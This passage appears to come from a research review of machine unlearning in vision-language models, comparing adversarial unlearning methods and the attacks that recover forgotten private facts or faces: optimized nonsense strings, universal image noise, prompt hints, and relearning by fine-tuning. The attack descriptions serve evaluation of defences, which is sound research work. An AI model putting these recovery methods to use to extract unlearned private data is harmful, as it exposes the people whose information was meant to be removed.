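The adversarial version of NPO made the model forget much more, but also lowered its score on related facts by another 12 points. General abilities such as reasoning barely changed. With LLaMA-3.1, adversarial gradient ascent did far more damage, lowering the score on related facts from 72.0 to 24.3.

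To measure resistance, Yuan and colleagues searched for meaningless strings of text that, added to a question, bring back the forgotten answer. Against ordinary NPO, the best strings raised the score by 15.25 points. Against the adversarial version they gained roughly half as much, so the training reduced recovery without stopping it. (The paper's summary puts recovery at 55.2% of questions. That appears to be the total score under attack, and the models already scored about 40 without one.)

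The strings worked almost as well when Yuan and colleagues made them on the original model, before it had unlearned anything. If a developer releases a model first and unlearns later, an attacker can therefore prepare the strings on the old copy.

It matters a lot where the disturbance enters the model. Yuan and colleagues got good results at the fourth layer and other early layers, but none when they disturbed the word embeddings at the model's input. They think a disturbance there alters the whole question, whereas a real attack only adds something to it. Image noise also reaches the language model through its input embeddings, but it alters only those that come from the image, not the question. The failure may therefore not carry over to images, but this would have to be tested.

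In principle, the method could protect against image noise even though it doesn't use any. If a noise pattern shifts the state at the fourth layer by less than κ, that shift is one of the disturbances the inner step is meant to search over. But the search takes only six steps and can easily miss the worst case.

### Noisy photographs in training

*AUVIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the audit) is the closest of these methods to SUA, and it trains on noisy photographs. It is designed to make LLaVA-1.5 stop recognising a chosen public figure without forgetting people who look similar. A small network takes a photograph's CLIP features and produces noise of up to 8/255 that makes the model more likely to name the person. The image encoder is then trained to keep the model from naming the person despite the noise. The two networks are trained in turns,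 and an extra loss term preserves recognition of the people most similar to the target.

One experiment used AUVIC to make a model unlearn Donald Trump. In group photographs that included him, the model failed to name him 93.6% of the time and still recognised 83.2% of the other people. With gradient ascent, the model failed to name him 84.5% of the time but recognised only 30.2% of the others. Without the noise in training, AUVIC's two figures fell to 83.2% and 60.4%.

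So noise in training made the forgetting more precise. But all these results come from ordinary photographs, and the researchers did not attack the finished model with any noise. They also tested whether the model names a person, which is simpler than recalling an address.

A model that withstood every possible noise pattern up to 12/255 on every photograph would also withstand SUA, because SUA uses one such pattern on every photograph. AUVIC's training falls well short of this because it limits noise to 8/255 and uses only the patterns that one small network produces. That network builds noise from each photograph's features, so it may never produce anything like a fixed pattern that works on all of them. Running SUA on an AUVIC model would show how much the training helps against this attack.

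As for tests, Chen, He and colleagues' audit did run SUA on ten unlearning methods, but none of the ten trains on noisy photographs.

### Disturbing the parameters

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents SARE, a method that disturbs the model's parameters during training, not its inputs or internal states. SARE targets hallucinated objects, which a model describes although they aren't in the picture, rather than private facts. The problem is similar because unlearned hallucinations also tend to come back after a little fine-tuning.

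Let N(θ) be high when the model is likely to hallucinate, and P(θ) be its loss on correct descriptions. Leaving out the weights on the terms, SARE minimises

[ max over ε of N(θ + ε) ] + P(θ), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where ε is a small change to the parameters. For small ρ, the first term is approximately

N(θ) + ρ · ‖∇N(θ)‖

The second term in this sum is the steepness of N, so SARE looks for parameters at which hallucinations are rare and stay rare when the parameters change slightly, as they do in fine-tuning.

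The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention at least one object not in the picture. For the original model, it was 49.4%. EFUF is an earlier method that uses the same kind of training data without the disturbance.

| Test | EFUF | SARE |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 41.8% | 34.4% |
| After relearning from 140 samples | 48.9% | 34.6% |
| After fine-tuning on about 10,000 ordinary samples | 48.2% | 37.9% |
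| With a prompt that demands a full list of objects | 50.5% | 39.9% |

EFUF lost nearly all its benefit after relearning on 140 samples, while SARE lost almost none. SARE's advantage was smaller on a second model, mPLUG-Owl, where relearning raised the rate from 37.3% to 45.8% with SARE and from 43.6% to 59.1% with EFUF.

Fang and colleagues attribute SARE's resistance to relearning to the reduced steepness. But they found that measuring steepness in models of this size took too much computation, so they used resistance to relearning as a stand-in. Their results show that SARE resists relearning, but can't show that reduced steepness is the reason.

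There is some reason to hope that such training also helps against noise. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, noise δ changes the output by Wδ. Changing the matrix instead by

(Wδ)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

has exactly the same effect on that input. A model that tolerates all small changes to its parameters must then tolerate some noise too. But SARE saves time by reusing stored image embeddings when it applies the disturbance, so it never disturbs the image encoder, which is the part that image noise reaches first. The "adversarial" test in the last row of the table changes only the wording of the prompt.

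### Resistance that comes from damage

A useless model can resist every attack, so Chen and colleagues' audit scores each model on both usefulness and resistance. The resistance score averages results across five ways of changing the question or the image, including SUA. Higher is better for both scores. The table includes five of the ten methods. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a copy of itself whose scores for the private answers have been lowered. SMFA trains a small add-on to refuse, then trims it to preserve other knowledge.

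| Model | Usefulness | Resistance to changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.421 | 0.631 |
| Retain-only | 0.444 | 0.688 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.066 | 0.971 |
| Gradient difference | 0.400 | 0.767 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.411 | 0.756 |
| UNDIAL | 0.454 | 0.731 |
| SMFA | 0.148 | 0.661 |

Gradient ascent, which badly damaged the model, has a perfect score on four of the five input attacks and 0.853 on the fifth, which uses text-only questions about the forgotten people.

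Across nine of the ten methods, the more useful models were not less resistant to recovery. Resistance and usefulness appear to trade off only when the tenth method, gradient ascent, is included. UNDIAL had the highest usefulness of all ten and the fourth-highest resistance, while SMFA lost most of its usefulness and resisted less than the retain-only model.

Gradient difference and MMUnlearner seem to offer the best compromise here, combining good resistance with usefulness of about 0.40. Some of gradient difference's resistance may come from damage to the model, which rarely answered multiple-choice questions about retained people correctly. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings for forgetting and usefulness without considering resistance, so other settings might resist better. The comparison includes none of the four methods described above, so it can't show whether training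 against disturbances offers a better compromise.

### Recovery without any noise

Even if image noise could not affect a model, unlearned content might be recoverable in other ways, most simply by adding a hint to the prompt. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three celebrities and retain seven others, using 500 photographs of each. They then asked the model to name the person in a photograph, with and without a sentence of background. For the football manager Alex Ferguson, the sentence described a veteran coach of competitive teams.

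The table shows how often six of the fourteen models that Lin and colleagues tested gave the right name. RMU scrambles a model's internal states for the forgotten examples, SLUG changes a single layer, and RAZOR edits selected layers of the image encoder. HFRU, which Lin and colleagues developed, trains the image encoder and penalises answers that contain the forgotten name.

| Model | Forgotten people | Forgotten, with hint | Retained people | Retained, with hint |
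|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77.3% | 89.7% | 81.1% | 95.0% |
| RMU | 46.0% | 79.3% | 40.6% | 79.9% |
| SLUG | 4.3% | 32.7% | 21.3% | 57.9% |
| RAZOR | 6.0% | 15.0% | 40.3% | 65.6% |
| MMUnlearner | 0% | 0% | 86.9% | 96.7% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that hints partly reactivate forgotten knowledge. For RMU, SLUG and RAZOR, however, the hint helped even more with the people the models were meant to remember, and it also helped the original model. Much of the gain probably comes from narrowing down the candidates for any face and making up for general damage. The models must still have connected the faces or the hints with the right names, though, so the forgetting was incomplete.

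MMUnlearner resisted the hints completely but did worse on a yes-or-no question. When the question named the forgotten person and asked whether the photograph showed them, the MMUnlearner model said yes 41% of the time, compared with 4% for HFRU's model. Lin and colleagues seem to count every "yes" as recognition, so a model that tends to agree with anything would also appear to recognize the person.

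Someone who can fine-tune the model has stronger options. Lin and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on some of the forgotten celebrities' photographs, using the original model's answers as labels. Retraining on 1% of the photographs undid more than 80% of SLUG's forgetting, while MMUnlearner's forgetting broke down only when they used at least half. If the 1% came from the training photographs, it was about 12 pictures, or four of each celebrity. A model might learn to match three names to three faces from so few pictures even if it had never seen them before, so fast relearning alone doesn't prove that the unlearned model had retained the names.

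Retraining on unrelated pictures avoids this problem because it supplies no names. When Lin and colleagues retrained models on up to 1,000 such pictures, the forgotten names did not come back, and the models got worse at naming the retained people. In the text-only research, by contrast, fine-tuning on unrelated facts did revive forgotten ones.

*POPS* assumes an attacker who can fine-tune the model and compute gradients but has neither the forget set nor the original model. The attack gets the unlearned model to produce what look like private examples, then fine-tunes the model on them. Because the true answers don't come from outside the model, recovering them this way is better evidence of stored knowledge than relearning from the forgotten data. However, the attacker also uses other, similar data, which can teach a model which answers are common.

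The headline result on MLLMU-Bench is an 82% recovery. In accuracy, the unlearned model scored 40.2%, the attacked model 42.9% and the model trained on the original data 43.5%. The attack regained 2.7 of the 3.3 points that separated the unlearned model from the trained one:

2.7 / 3.3 ≈ 82%

Unlearning had removed so little by this measure that the near-complete recovery amounts to fewer than three extra correct answers per hundred questions.
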